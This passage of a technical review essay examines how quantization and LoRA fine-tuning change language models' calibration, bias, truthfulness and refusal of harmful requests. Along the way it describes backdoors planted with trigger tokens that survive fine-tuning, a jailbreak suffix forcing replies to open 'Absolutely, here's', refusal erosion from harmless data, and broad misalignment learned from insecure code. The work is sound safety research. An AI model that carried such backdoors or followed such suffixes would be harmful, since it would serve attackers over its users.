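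In the four models with about 7 billion weights, average confidence in the chosen answer was between 96 and 97% both before and after quantization, but the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points. This is worse than if the models had become less confident. The usual summary of this paper, that quantization lowers confidence, is therefore only half right.

Proskurina and colleagues also found that confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure. This is partly because the same change in logits moves a probability near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. In a two-way choice, lowering the logit by 0.2 reduces a probability of 50% to 45%, but reduces 95% only to 94%. The pattern would therefore appear even if the logits changed equally on all questions.

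Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, tested whether quantisation affects confidence differently across subject areas. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and as a Q5_K_M build, with the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as its confidence. Cacioli measured AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, and the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Meta-d′ scores how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and d′ scores performance on the questions themselves. An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as informative as the model's performance would predict.

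| Subject | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

Arts drops from first place to last at 5 bits when subjects are ranked by M-ratio, but the ranking by AUROC stays the same. Cacioli concludes that quantization did not change the confidence signal and reordered the subjects only on the normalised measure, M-ratio, because d′ changed by different amounts in different subjects.

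Even the reordering of subjects may be noise. In Cacioli's earlier test of the same model, also at 5 bits but on other questions, science was the weakest subject, with an M-ratio of 0.79. Here it is the strongest, at 1.35. (The paper elsewhere names arts as the weakest subject in both tests, so one of the two statements must be wrong.) Because the M-ratio varies this much between question sets at the same precision, it can't show that changing the precision reordered the subjects. It is also unstable when d′ is small, and d′ was below 0.9 throughout. The AUROC figures suggest only that, for this one model, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well at 5 bits as at 16. No subject's AUROC changed by more than 0.04.

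The same study trained LoRA adapters to raise the model's confidence in its correct science answers. The gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′ in science didn't improve, which can happen when individual confidence scores also spread out. Science accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.4%. Cacioli did not train a version with full fine-tuning, so it's unclear from this experiment whether the adapter's low rank mattered. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same data, train to the same accuracy, and then measure ECE.

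### Bias scores that stay level while answers flip

Most studies of bias under quantization use the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). In a typical item, the model reads about a man and a woman at an engineering event and has to pick which one is the engineer. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct choice is "unknown", and choosing the man follows the stereotype.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, ran BBQ and twelve other bias datasets on ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They quantized each model in five ways and collected 5.1 million responses from the 50 quantized models and the ten originals. On the nine multiple-choice datasets, they counted the option with the highest probability per token as the model's answer, so every question had an answer before and after quantization.

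After correction for multiple testing, 11.4% of the aggregate bias scores changed significantly, and they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Where the aggregate score did not change significantly, 13 to 14% of answers on BBQ and a word-association test still switched between biased and unbiased, as did 21% of answers in a set of multi-turn conversations.

The 21% figure is the one people quote, but it is the least reliable. It depends on Llama Guard 3's labels for the conversations, whereas the multiple-choice figures don't need a judge. When a human annotator checked Llama Guard 3's labels on three other datasets, only 64% of the changes it had flagged were real.

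Uncertainty predicted the flips well. Hua and colleagues measured it as the entropy of the option probabilities $p_k$, scaled so that an even split among $K$ options gives 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

With three options, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of about 0.1. On BBQ, 21% of the answers with entropy above 0.66 changed after rounding, compared with 6% of those below 0.33. On a dataset about stigmatised conditions, where the models were almost certain of the "can't tell" answer, under 1% of answers changed.

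To test whether uncertainty causes flips, Hua and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B with LoRA. One learned to firmly prefer the "unknown" answer, and the other learned to spread its probability between that answer and the stereotype. After 4-bit rounding, the less certain version flipped more often. They acknowledge that the training may have changed other things too, but the result matches the margin formula's prediction, and reward models behave the same way.

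Plain 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the aggregate scores, compared with 9 to 13% for the four 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

### Effects on particular groups

An average over all questions can also hide opposite changes for different groups of people. Hua and colleagues highlight two extremes on BBQ. Biased answers about short people fell by 14.1 points in one 4-bit build, and biased answers about men rose by 18.6 points in another. The first build comes from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the second from the 0.5-billion one, although Hua and colleagues present these as changes within the same model. The small model became more biased about both sexes, since its biased answers about women also rose, by 17.0 points.

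A better example comes from the 14B model alone. Averaged over its five builds, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3 points, while those about Nigerians rose by 11.0. Neither interval includes zero. But the two groups have only 64 and 40 questions, and they stand out because they moved furthest of all the groups tested. The true gap between the two changes is therefore probably smaller than 21 points.

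### New stereotypes, or fewer refusals to guess

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, counted only changes from non-stereotyped to stereotyped answers. They asked three chat models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, five times each at a low temperature, and kept the questions on which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer. The table shows the share of those questions on which the model gave at least one stereotyped answer after plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

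| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 2.5 to 5.6% at 4 bits and a perplexity rise under 3% in all three models, which doesn't match its tables. Perplexity was a poor guide to stereotyping, since Mistral-7B had the smallest perplexity rise at 4 bits and the most new stereotypes. Fluency is also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The model that Masud and Shefa trained to favour pandas stayed fluent at 4 bits while its preference shifted.

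These counts include only new stereotyped answers and leave out the questions that improved. Five fresh samples from the 16-bit model would also have produced a few new stereotyped answers, and the 8-bit column is a rough guide to how many. The 4-bit figures are well above it, so they aren't just sampling noise. At 3 bits, stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% on the questions where the original model almost always chose the stereotype. The net effect at 3 bits was still harmful, because the stereotyped share of all answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2% and the "unknown" share fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

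Rath and Maliakkal think compression removes the restraint that chat training added and exposes stereotypes from pretraining. Random guessing among three options would also raise the share of stereotyped answers towards one third. Mistral-7B's share exceeded one third at 3 bits, which guessing can't explain, but the other two models' shares stayed below it.

Other models become more reluctant to answer. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, also used BBQ questions whose text settles the answer, so "unknown" is wrong on those questions. Of their 50 quantized configurations, 26 gave fewer biased answers than the original model, and 20 of those also said "unknown" more often when the answer was available. With weights and activations at 8 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B's rate of biased answers fell by 15.1 points, which would look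 like an improvement on a bias score alone, but its rate of mistaken "unknowns" rose by 16.0 points and its accuracy barely changed (43.3% to 42.9%).

The wording of the question mattered too. Paxton and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for the same thing, and the biased-answer rate moved in the same direction under all five in only 14 of the 50 configurations. If each direction were a coin toss, about 3 configurations would show this agreement. Some configurations therefore do tend to move the rate in one direction, but for most configurations an auditor using a single prompt could report either an increase or a decrease.

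Whether quantization appears to raise or lower bias can also depend on the measure. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested two chat models and two reasoning models with three quantization methods. Strong compression seemed to reduce bias when they compared the probabilities of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, but it had made both kinds of sentence less likely because the model had become less certain overall. In generated answers, bias tended to rise slightly. On ambiguous BBQ questions, where a bias score of 0 means no leaning, Llama-3.1-8B's score went from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and 6.3 with 4-bit GPTQ. Qwen2.5-14B's score went from 2.2 to 1.6 with AWQ and 3.0 with GPTQ.

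Llama's three 8-bit copies scored between 5.3 and 5.9, a rise at least half as large as the one at 4 bits, even though their rounding errors are much smaller. Part of the change may therefore come from something other than rounding, perhaps a difference in software between the original and the copies.

Marcuzzi and colleagues also report much less toxic text after compression. With 4-bit GPTQ, the toxic share of continuations fell from 56.5% to 25.6% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 88.9% to 87.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the drop may reflect lost ability, because the prompts steered the models towards toxic text and the compressed models tended to follow instructions less well.

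### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Multiple-choice tests may miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. *QuantiBias* tested Qwen3.6-27B both ways. The model refused 97.9% of directly harmful requests at 16 bits and 97.7% in a 1-bit build, and its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions stayed near 97%. But when it answered open-ended questions in eight languages, a judge from another developer found a stereotype in 23.8% of its answers at 4 bits, 26.7% at 2 bits and 26.6% at 1 bit.

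This is good evidence that the standard checks miss something, but weak evidence that quantization causes it. The study didn't run this open-ended test on the original 16-bit model, which might also produce stereotypes in a quarter of its answers. Below 4 bits, the trend depends on the judge. A small judge from the Qwen family found far fewer stereotypes, but the share of answers it flagged nearly doubled, from 4.2% at 4 bits to 7.8% at 1 bit. When a third model graded 48 of the 1-bit answers that this judge had flagged, it found no biased content in 10 of them.

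A second open-ended benchmark gives stronger evidence. Between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds, the share of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% as scored by the outside judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% as scored by the Qwen judge. With about 960 prompts per build, chance can't easily explain either rise. Open-ended bias worsened in this model without a fall in the refusal rate, which was 97.8% at 4-bit and 98.4% at 2-bit. Asking the model to reason before it answered roughly halved the stereotypes the Qwen judge found, but made almost no difference in Gemma-4-31B.

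### Truthfulness, moral judgement and sycophancy

Most 4-bit models still recognise false statements. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to label simple statements as true or false, including negated statements and pairs joined by "and" or "or". Llama-3.1-8B labelled 97.2% of plain statements correctly at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. The exception was the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on "and" statements dropped from 91.8% to 73.7%. The GPTQ version scored 93.4% on the same statements.

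TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Accuracy on its main multiple-choice version fell slightly, by 0.5 to 2.7 points, in all four 4-bit builds of two Llama models. Fu and colleagues also found that quantized models told to lie gave false answers even though probes of their activations still distinguished true statements from false ones. Following that instruction would count as damage from quantization only if the original model resisted it.

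Low precision seems to harm a model's recall of exact facts more than its ability to judge statements. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models that write shell commands invent software packages, which is a security risk because an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. In a model with half a billion weights, rounding to 8 bits raised the rate from 40.6% to 43.0%, and rounding to 4 bits raised it much more.

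There is little evidence on moral judgement, and it is old. *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (2024) found that two 7-billion-parameter models scored higher on tests of commonsense morality and virtue after their weights were quantized. The 3-bit copy answered some ethical questions that the original had declined. When the key-value cache was quantized, the models declined more questions and scored lower. These scores therefore depend partly on willingness to answer, so a higher score may reflect fewer refusals rather than better moral judgement.

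Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe, seems to be untested under quantization. A simple test would be to ask a model factual questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion attached, and compare how often the opinion changes the answer at 16 bits and at 4 bits.

### How much a stable average proves

A model's answer can flip even when its leaning has hardly changed. Suppose a model gives "unknown" a probability of 51% and the stereotype 49%, and rounding reverses the two figures. Sampling the original model twice would also have given different answers about half the time. Many of the flips that Hua and colleagues counted are probably of this kind. A flip rate counts them the same as more serious changes, such as when a model that was 95% sure of "unknown" now names a group. Comparing the probability of the stereotyped answer to each question before and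 after rounding would distinguish the two cases.

Even when a model is nearly tied between two decisions, the choice can matter to the person affected. If a compressed screening tool becomes harsher on 5% of applicants from one group and more lenient on 5% from another group of equal size, its average is unchanged but the first group is worse off. I would count a value as preserved only if the average stays the same within each group that the decision affects.

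Few benchmarks have enough questions about each group to rule out small shifts. Under the formula Singh uses, an auditor needs about 320 questions per group to rule out a shift of 5 points when churn is 13%. With BBQ's 64 questions about short people, the auditor could rule out only shifts larger than about 11 points.

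## Whether LoRA protects or erodes the safety a model already has

Unlike rounding, fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction set by the new training data. People who adapt a finished chat model usually want to add a skill or a style, not improve its refusals. Most of them use LoRA. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) retrieved the settings of 49,982 adapters from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and about 96% of them were LoRA adapters.

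Some expect LoRA to preserve most of what safety training put into the weights, because a low-rank update can change each layer in only a few independent directions. Critics reply that a few directions are enough to weaken safety, since a rank-one edit can remove refusal, and that in one well-known experiment LoRA left models less safe than full fine-tuning did.

### Harmless data and harmful answers

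The concern goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, cite its finding that ten adversarial examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo consistently unsafe. According to Taraghi and colleagues, it also found that full fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety, and that some parameter-efficient methods might do more damage.

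Bach and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning on harmless data can do a lot of damage to a model's safety. They attached rank-32 adapters to two of the attention matrices in three chat models and trained them for one pass through Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers. The rate of harmful replies to 382 dangerous requests rose from 1.4% to 25.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 to 24.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0 to 21.4% in Llama-2-7B. These figures don't show whether full fine-tuning would have done more damage.

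Bach and colleagues did compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on another measure, the loss on each of 330 harmful instructions before and after training. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.99 in all three models under LoRA, and between 0.85 and 0.99 under full fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning leaves the safety mechanisms largely intact but moves them to less influential regions of the weights.

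A high correlation isn't enough to show that LoRA preserves safety. If training lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would still be exactly 1. LoRA training on Dolly kept the correlation at 0.99, yet the resulting models answered a fifth to a quarter of the dangerous requests. The cosine of the refusal direction had the same weakness in quantized models.

### Adapters against learned prompts

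Taraghi and colleagues ran the largest audit of parameter-efficient methods. They used LoRA at rank 4, IA3, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning separately to train four chat models on harmless conversations. IA3 learns vectors that rescale some of a layer's internal values. The two prompt methods leave the weights unchanged and learn artificial token embeddings that the model processes along with the user's text. The researchers then used Llama Guard 2 to judge each model's replies to 330 harmful instructions.

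Across 235 usable models, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.6 points, which was not significant. The median rose slightly under LoRA and IA3 and fell under the prompt methods. P-Tuning was also the least predictable, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA3. The starting model mattered about as much as the method:

| Model | Safe replies before | After training |
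|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9% | Little change under any method |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1% | Near zero change with LoRA and IA3, losses with the prompt methods; the only significant average fall |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9% | Near zero change with LoRA and IA3, losses with P-Tuning |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2% | Often safer with LoRA and IA3, with the largest losses under P-Tuning |

Mistral's gains can't be an example of LoRA preserving safety, because the model's developers released it without safety-specific training and nearly half its replies were unsafe before fine-tuning. It had room to improve, and it was fine-tuned on conversations written by other AI models. That training data may also explain why LoRA did little harm here but a lot in the Dolly experiment, although the rank, learning rates and test prompts also differed.

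The audit is evidence that LoRA preserves safety better than learned prompts do. It included no fully fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning. It also counts against the usual argument for LoRA's safety, which is that changing fewer weights protects refusal. The prompt methods change no weights, so by that argument they should have been the safest of the four methods.

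### Image generators and planted behaviour

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, though in image generators. They took versions of Stable Diffusion trained with eleven different methods not to produce nudity, violence and similar content, and fine-tuned each one on harmless captioned photographs. Safety held up better under LoRA for six of the methods and worse for four, with one tie. The biggest differences favoured LoRA. For example, the version trained with STEREO scored 0.92 for robustness after LoRA and 0.38 after full fine-tuning.

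However, the LoRA runs lasted one to three epochs (passes through the data) and the full runs ten to twenty, so the gaps between their scores are weak evidence about the effect of rank. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret. By the published formula, a model that fine-tuning had left unchanged would score 0.5, and the top score of 1.000 would require harmfulness to fall by more than seven points in a version where it started at 0.2. The scores must have been scaled some other way, so only their order is usable.

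Experiments on backdoors give better evidence that LoRA preserves earlier behaviour. A backdoor is an unwanted response to a trigger, planted in a model by an attacker. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA. For example, a model that rates the sentiment of a review would give the attacker's chosen label whenever the text contained the token "mn", or a fixed sentence about a 3D movie. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data and checked whether the trigger still worked.

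On two sentiment tasks, the trigger succeeded less often after full fine-tuning than after LoRA in all twelve comparisons, with average success rates of 45% and 97%. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the trigger succeeded at least 98% of the time after either method. Accuracy on clean text was within four points in every sentiment comparison, so LoRA did not preserve the backdoor simply by learning the task less well. With LoRA, LLaMA's accuracy on one sentiment task rose from 51%, no better than guessing, to 96%, and the triggers still worked every time.

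Refusal resembles a backdoor in that harmless training data contain no dangerous requests, just as clean reviews contain no trigger. Neither dataset directly trains the model to keep or drop the old response, so if LoRA preserves backdoors, it might also preserve refusal.

Luong and Chen don't think the low rank is what preserves the backdoor. They use a linear model in which the right label's lead over the attacker's label, on a triggered input, is a negative part from the original weights plus a positive part from the adapter. If the adapter is multiplied by a factor $s$, the lead turns positive at

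$$s > \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of the adapter, or the most that each can stretch an input. $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ is the strength of the trigger's effect relative to $\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}$, and $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how far the adapter favours the right label even when the trigger is present. The adapter's rank isn't one of the terms. The backdoor survives because trained adapters are weak relative to the original weights and don't favour the right label enough.

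They checked this by multiplying a trained LLaMA adapter by increasingly large factors. The backdoor stayed almost as effective until the factor passed a threshold, then abruptly failed. At a factor of 128, accuracy on clean text also fell.

This suggests how both sides could be right, since a small update, like a rounding error, mostly changes behaviour that has a narrow margin. A backdoor that works on more than 95% of triggered inputs before fine-tuning probably has a wide margin. Refusals of borderline requests often have narrow ones, and a higher learning rate or a longer run would put more of these refusals at risk at any LoRA rank.

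### Where LoRA ended less safe

The best-known result on the other side comes from models that read images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied LLaVA, a version of the chat model Vicuna fine-tuned on pictures paired with questions and answers. LLaVA exists in fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions trained on the same data. They gave the models text-only requests and counted a reply as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase. The suffix in the third column is an instruction to open the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

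| Model and training data | Harmful requests, full / LoRA | With suffix, full / LoRA | XSTest unsafe prompts, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all data | 6.5% / 10.6% | 78.3% / 82.3% | 26.5% / 31.0% |
| 7B, harmful examples removed | 5.8% / 6.0% | 73.3% / 76.0% | 22.5% / 21.5% |
| 13B, all data | 2.1% / 4.4% | 74.2% / 82.7% | 10.0% / 14.5% |
| 13B, harmful examples removed | 1.7% / 1.0% | 63.5% / 63.3% | 6.5% / 10.5% |

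When trained on all the data, LoRA was less safe in all six comparisons. Zong and colleagues then ran Llama Guard over the training set and found at least 247 harmful examples. They suggest that LoRA learned more from these few examples because it learns more readily from small amounts of data. After they removed the examples and retrained, LoRA was less safe in three comparisons and safer in three.

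That supports their explanation, with some reservations. On XSTest the 13B gap hardly changed, from 4.5 points to 4.0 (eight prompts out of 200). Each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run could change a gap of this size. The 8.5-point gap with the suffix is harder to attribute to chance. Even the cleaned models were less safe than Vicuna, which answered 49.8% of the suffix requests at 13B and 69.4% at 7B. Training on pictures and harmless questions had weakened refusal under both methods.

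### Whether the two methods had learned equally

LoRA can lower a model's refusal rate less than full fine-tuning does simply because it learns less of the new task. Suppose full fine-tuning raises the task score by 20 points and lowers the refusal rate by 6, while LoRA raises the score by 10 and lowers refusal by 4. For each point gained on the task, LoRA lowers refusal by 0.4 points and full fine-tuning by only 0.3. Training both methods on the same data for the same number of epochs doesn't make the comparison fair, because a given learning rate affects a pair of small matrices differently from the full weights. A fair test would train each method at several learning rates and lengths, and compare refusal at points where the task scores match.

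Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) make this argument more generally in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They criticise researchers for picking ranks, learning rates and stopping points almost arbitrarily. The experiments on Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, two methods meant to protect refusals, adapted different layers, used different settings and scored the results with different judges. They argue that safety researchers should choose these settings for task accuracy, as people do when they fine-tune a model for real use.

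In their own experiments, safety depended on when training stopped. They used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on school mathematics, science questions and other checkable tasks, and tested the models on 1,840 unsafe prompts after every epoch. Harmful replies generally rose during the first and second epochs and then fell, while task accuracy kept climbing. By the fifth epoch, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training. Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended with more harmful replies on average.

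An experimenter who stops after one epoch may therefore measure a model when it is most harmful. Bach and colleagues trained for one epoch on Dolly, so their figures of 21 to 26% might have fallen with more training, although Dolly is a different kind of data. If an experimenter compares LoRA and full fine-tuning after the same number of steps, one method could also be near its peak of harm while the other is past it.

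Checking task accuracy isn't enough either. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with the request. If one method learns the answer format faster than the other, it will look less safe for that reason.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) tuned the learning rates of both methods in the same way, which none of the comparisons above did. The researchers trained a 400-million-weight encoder to label user prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 random seeds per method. They decided in advance to count average scores within 2 points as equivalent.

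| Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (0.0002 and 0.00002) | 82.57% | 84.63% | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Chosen by search (0.00005 and 0.000005) | 84.45% | 84.07% | -0.37 (-0.75 to 0.00) |

At the conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning scored higher than LoRA, and the interval for the difference extended beyond the 2-point equivalence limit. The search tried six rates for each method on separate data, and LoRA was much more sensitive to the choice. At the conventional rates, LoRA scored 3.4 points below its best result, and full fine-tuning scored 0.2 points below its own. At five times the conventional rate, LoRA dropped to 68.0%, while full fine-tuning scored 83.2%. With tuned rates, the two methods were equivalent, and LoRA's standard deviation across seeds was 0.65 points instead of 1.99.

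The experiment measures how well a model learns to recognise dangerous prompts, not whether a chat model still refuses them. It matters for the LoRA debate because an apparent advantage for full fine-tuning disappeared when only the learning rates changed. The gaps Zong and colleagues found on plain requests and XSTest were similar in size to that advantage, at 2 to 5 points.

Models with similar accuracy on the training task may still behave differently on other prompts. Alderete and colleagues also trained a decoder of the same size to give a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. Its accuracy was 82.7% with LoRA and 82.6% with full fine-tuning. On prompts from another source, the LoRA version flagged 29.1% of harmless but alarming requests and 88.4% of toxic ones, while the fully fine-tuned version flagged 34.2% and 93.0%. LoRA therefore produced a more permissive classifier, at least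 at these untuned learning rates.

By this standard, Luong and Chen have the soundest comparison so far, because their models reached similar accuracy under both methods. Their result favours the view that LoRA preserves more, but they tested planted triggers in classifiers. Zong and colleagues held the data fixed and found general helpfulness nearly as good with LoRA as with full fine-tuning (46.8 against 49.0 at 7B, and 53.6 against 54.0 at 13B). They don't report how well the two versions learned the image tasks.

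### Does a higher rank forget more?

If low rank protects a model, then raising the rank should make it forget more. Biderman and colleagues reported this in 2024 for models trained to follow instructions, in a study that later papers cite as the main evidence that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and also forgets less. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that rank hardly matters when the old and new tasks are dissimilar. The proposed law is

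$$F = a\,(1 - \cos^2\theta) + b$$

where $F$ is the forgetting of an earlier task, $\theta$ is the smallest angle between the sets of directions in which the two tasks push the weights, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants.

On artificial tasks with controlled angles, forgetting varied by less than 1% between ranks 1 and 32. It varied more on real tasks. A vision model that learned ten sets of images in turn lost 8.6% of its accuracy on earlier sets at rank 4, 13.5% at rank 8 and 12.7% at rank 16. RoBERTa, trained on a series of language tasks, lost 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8% at the same ranks. Steele calls forgetting approximately independent of rank, but going from rank 4 to rank 8 increased it by more than half in the vision model and by about a quarter in RoBERTa. With only three ranks and a few seeds tested, a moderate effect of rank is quite possible.

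The rank comparison also has an equal-learning problem, because Steele kept $\alpha$ at 16 throughout. Under the usual LoRA formula, the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ falls from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16, so the larger adapters' updates are scaled by a smaller factor. Forgetting might rise faster with rank if $\alpha/r$ were held constant.

The law is odd because the fitted $a$ is positive, which means the model forgets most when the two tasks push the weights at right angles. A standard expansion of the old task's loss suggests the opposite, because the main interference term vanishes at a right angle. On the image tasks, the simple correlation between angle and forgetting was negative (-0.51), which Steele attributes to differences in task difficulty. None of the tasks involved refusal, and these studies did not measure the angle between safety training and an ordinary fine-tune. The result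 is little more than a reason not to assume that a small rank protects safety.

### Broad misalignment from insecure code

In one case, a lower LoRA rank made a model behave worse. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from narrow harmful training. For example, a model trained on code with unmarked security flaws may voice hostile or dangerous opinions on subjects unrelated to code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of such code at four LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, then sampled 800 answers per model to eight open-ended questions.

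| Update | Misaligned answers | Share of coherent prose that was misaligned | Answers with insecure code | Movement towards misalignment (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | positive |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | | | -0.10 |

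The third column helps check whether misalignment fell only because the models answered in code more often at higher ranks, since code can't express an opinion. Misalignment also fell within the prose answers. The last column compares the average change in the model's activations with a "persona" direction, which is the difference between activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. A random direction would score about zero.

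Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code. They argue that a rank-1 adapter lacks this freedom, so the easiest way for it to fit the data is to strengthen a general disposition towards misbehaviour that the model already contains.

This pattern could also arise because the runs learned the task to different degrees. The rank-1 adapter caused the most misalignment and wrote little insecure code, so it may have learned the task least. If harm rises early in training and falls later, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw on harmless data, a low rank might keep the model at the stage before harm falls. The main LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, half that of full fine-tuning, whereas Alderete and colleagues' search favoured a LoRA rate ten times that of full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt varied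 the learning rate and number of epochs for full fine-tuning, and at most 1.6% of the coherent prose was misaligned in any run. A similar grid of rank-1 runs would show whether more epochs or a higher learning rate reduces misalignment at that rank.

The effect also appeared only in the largest model. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at every rank.

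### Why full fine-tuning is not LoRA at unlimited rank

Drake and Eberstadt reject reading the table as a single scale with full fine-tuning at the far end, because the sign in the last column changes. Raising the rank reduces movement towards the persona direction to +0.05, but full fine-tuning moves the model the other way, which no LoRA rank they tried did. The reversal appeared in all four of their fully fine-tuned seeds.

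This isn't decisive by itself. The highest rank tested was 64, and the trend from +0.17 to +0.11 to +0.05 could cross zero at a higher rank. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the model away from the persona, by nearly the same amount as insecure code did (-0.065 on average, against -0.073). The reversal is therefore a general effect of full fine-tuning in this set-up, not a reaction to harmful data.

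The algebra of training gives a firmer reason. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, one step of full fine-tuning changes the weights by $-\eta G$. LoRA takes its steps in $A$ and $B$ instead. Writing $s$ for $\alpha/r$, the resulting change in the weights is, to first order,

$$-\eta s^2\left(G A^{\top}A + B B^{\top} G\right)$$

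LoRA multiplies the gradient by $A^{\top}A$ and $BB^{\top}$, which are large in directions where the adapter is already strong. A direction that grows early therefore receives larger updates later. This happens even when $r$ is large enough for $BA$ to represent any change to the matrix, so removing the limit on rank doesn't make LoRA equivalent to full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also changes parts of the model that LoRA usually leaves unchanged, such as the token embeddings.

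Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025), cited by Drake and Eberstadt, found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights that full fine-tuning doesn't. In Drake and Eberstadt's own models, LoRA updates from training on insecure code aligned with the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning can also erode safety. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-weight model on openly bad medical advice, it gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. This difference between datasets was far larger than the difference between fine-tuning methods on insecure code.

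The eight questions don't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so the misalignment they measure is also distinct from loss of refusal. Another of the paper's measurements may be closer to refusal. It compares the change in each model's activations with the difference between the chat model and its base version. The chat models moved back towards the base version under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, on both secure and insecure code, with cosines of -0.75 to -0.80. Full fine-tuning changed the activations about twice as much as LoRA, so it also moved them about twice as far back. Some of this movement may come from the plain-text training format, which left out the chat markers. If refusal weakens as a model moves back towards its base version, full fine-tuning would have weakened it more than LoRA did, even though full fine-tuning produced almost no misaligned answers.

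## Whether safety taught through LoRA matches safety taught by full fine-tuning

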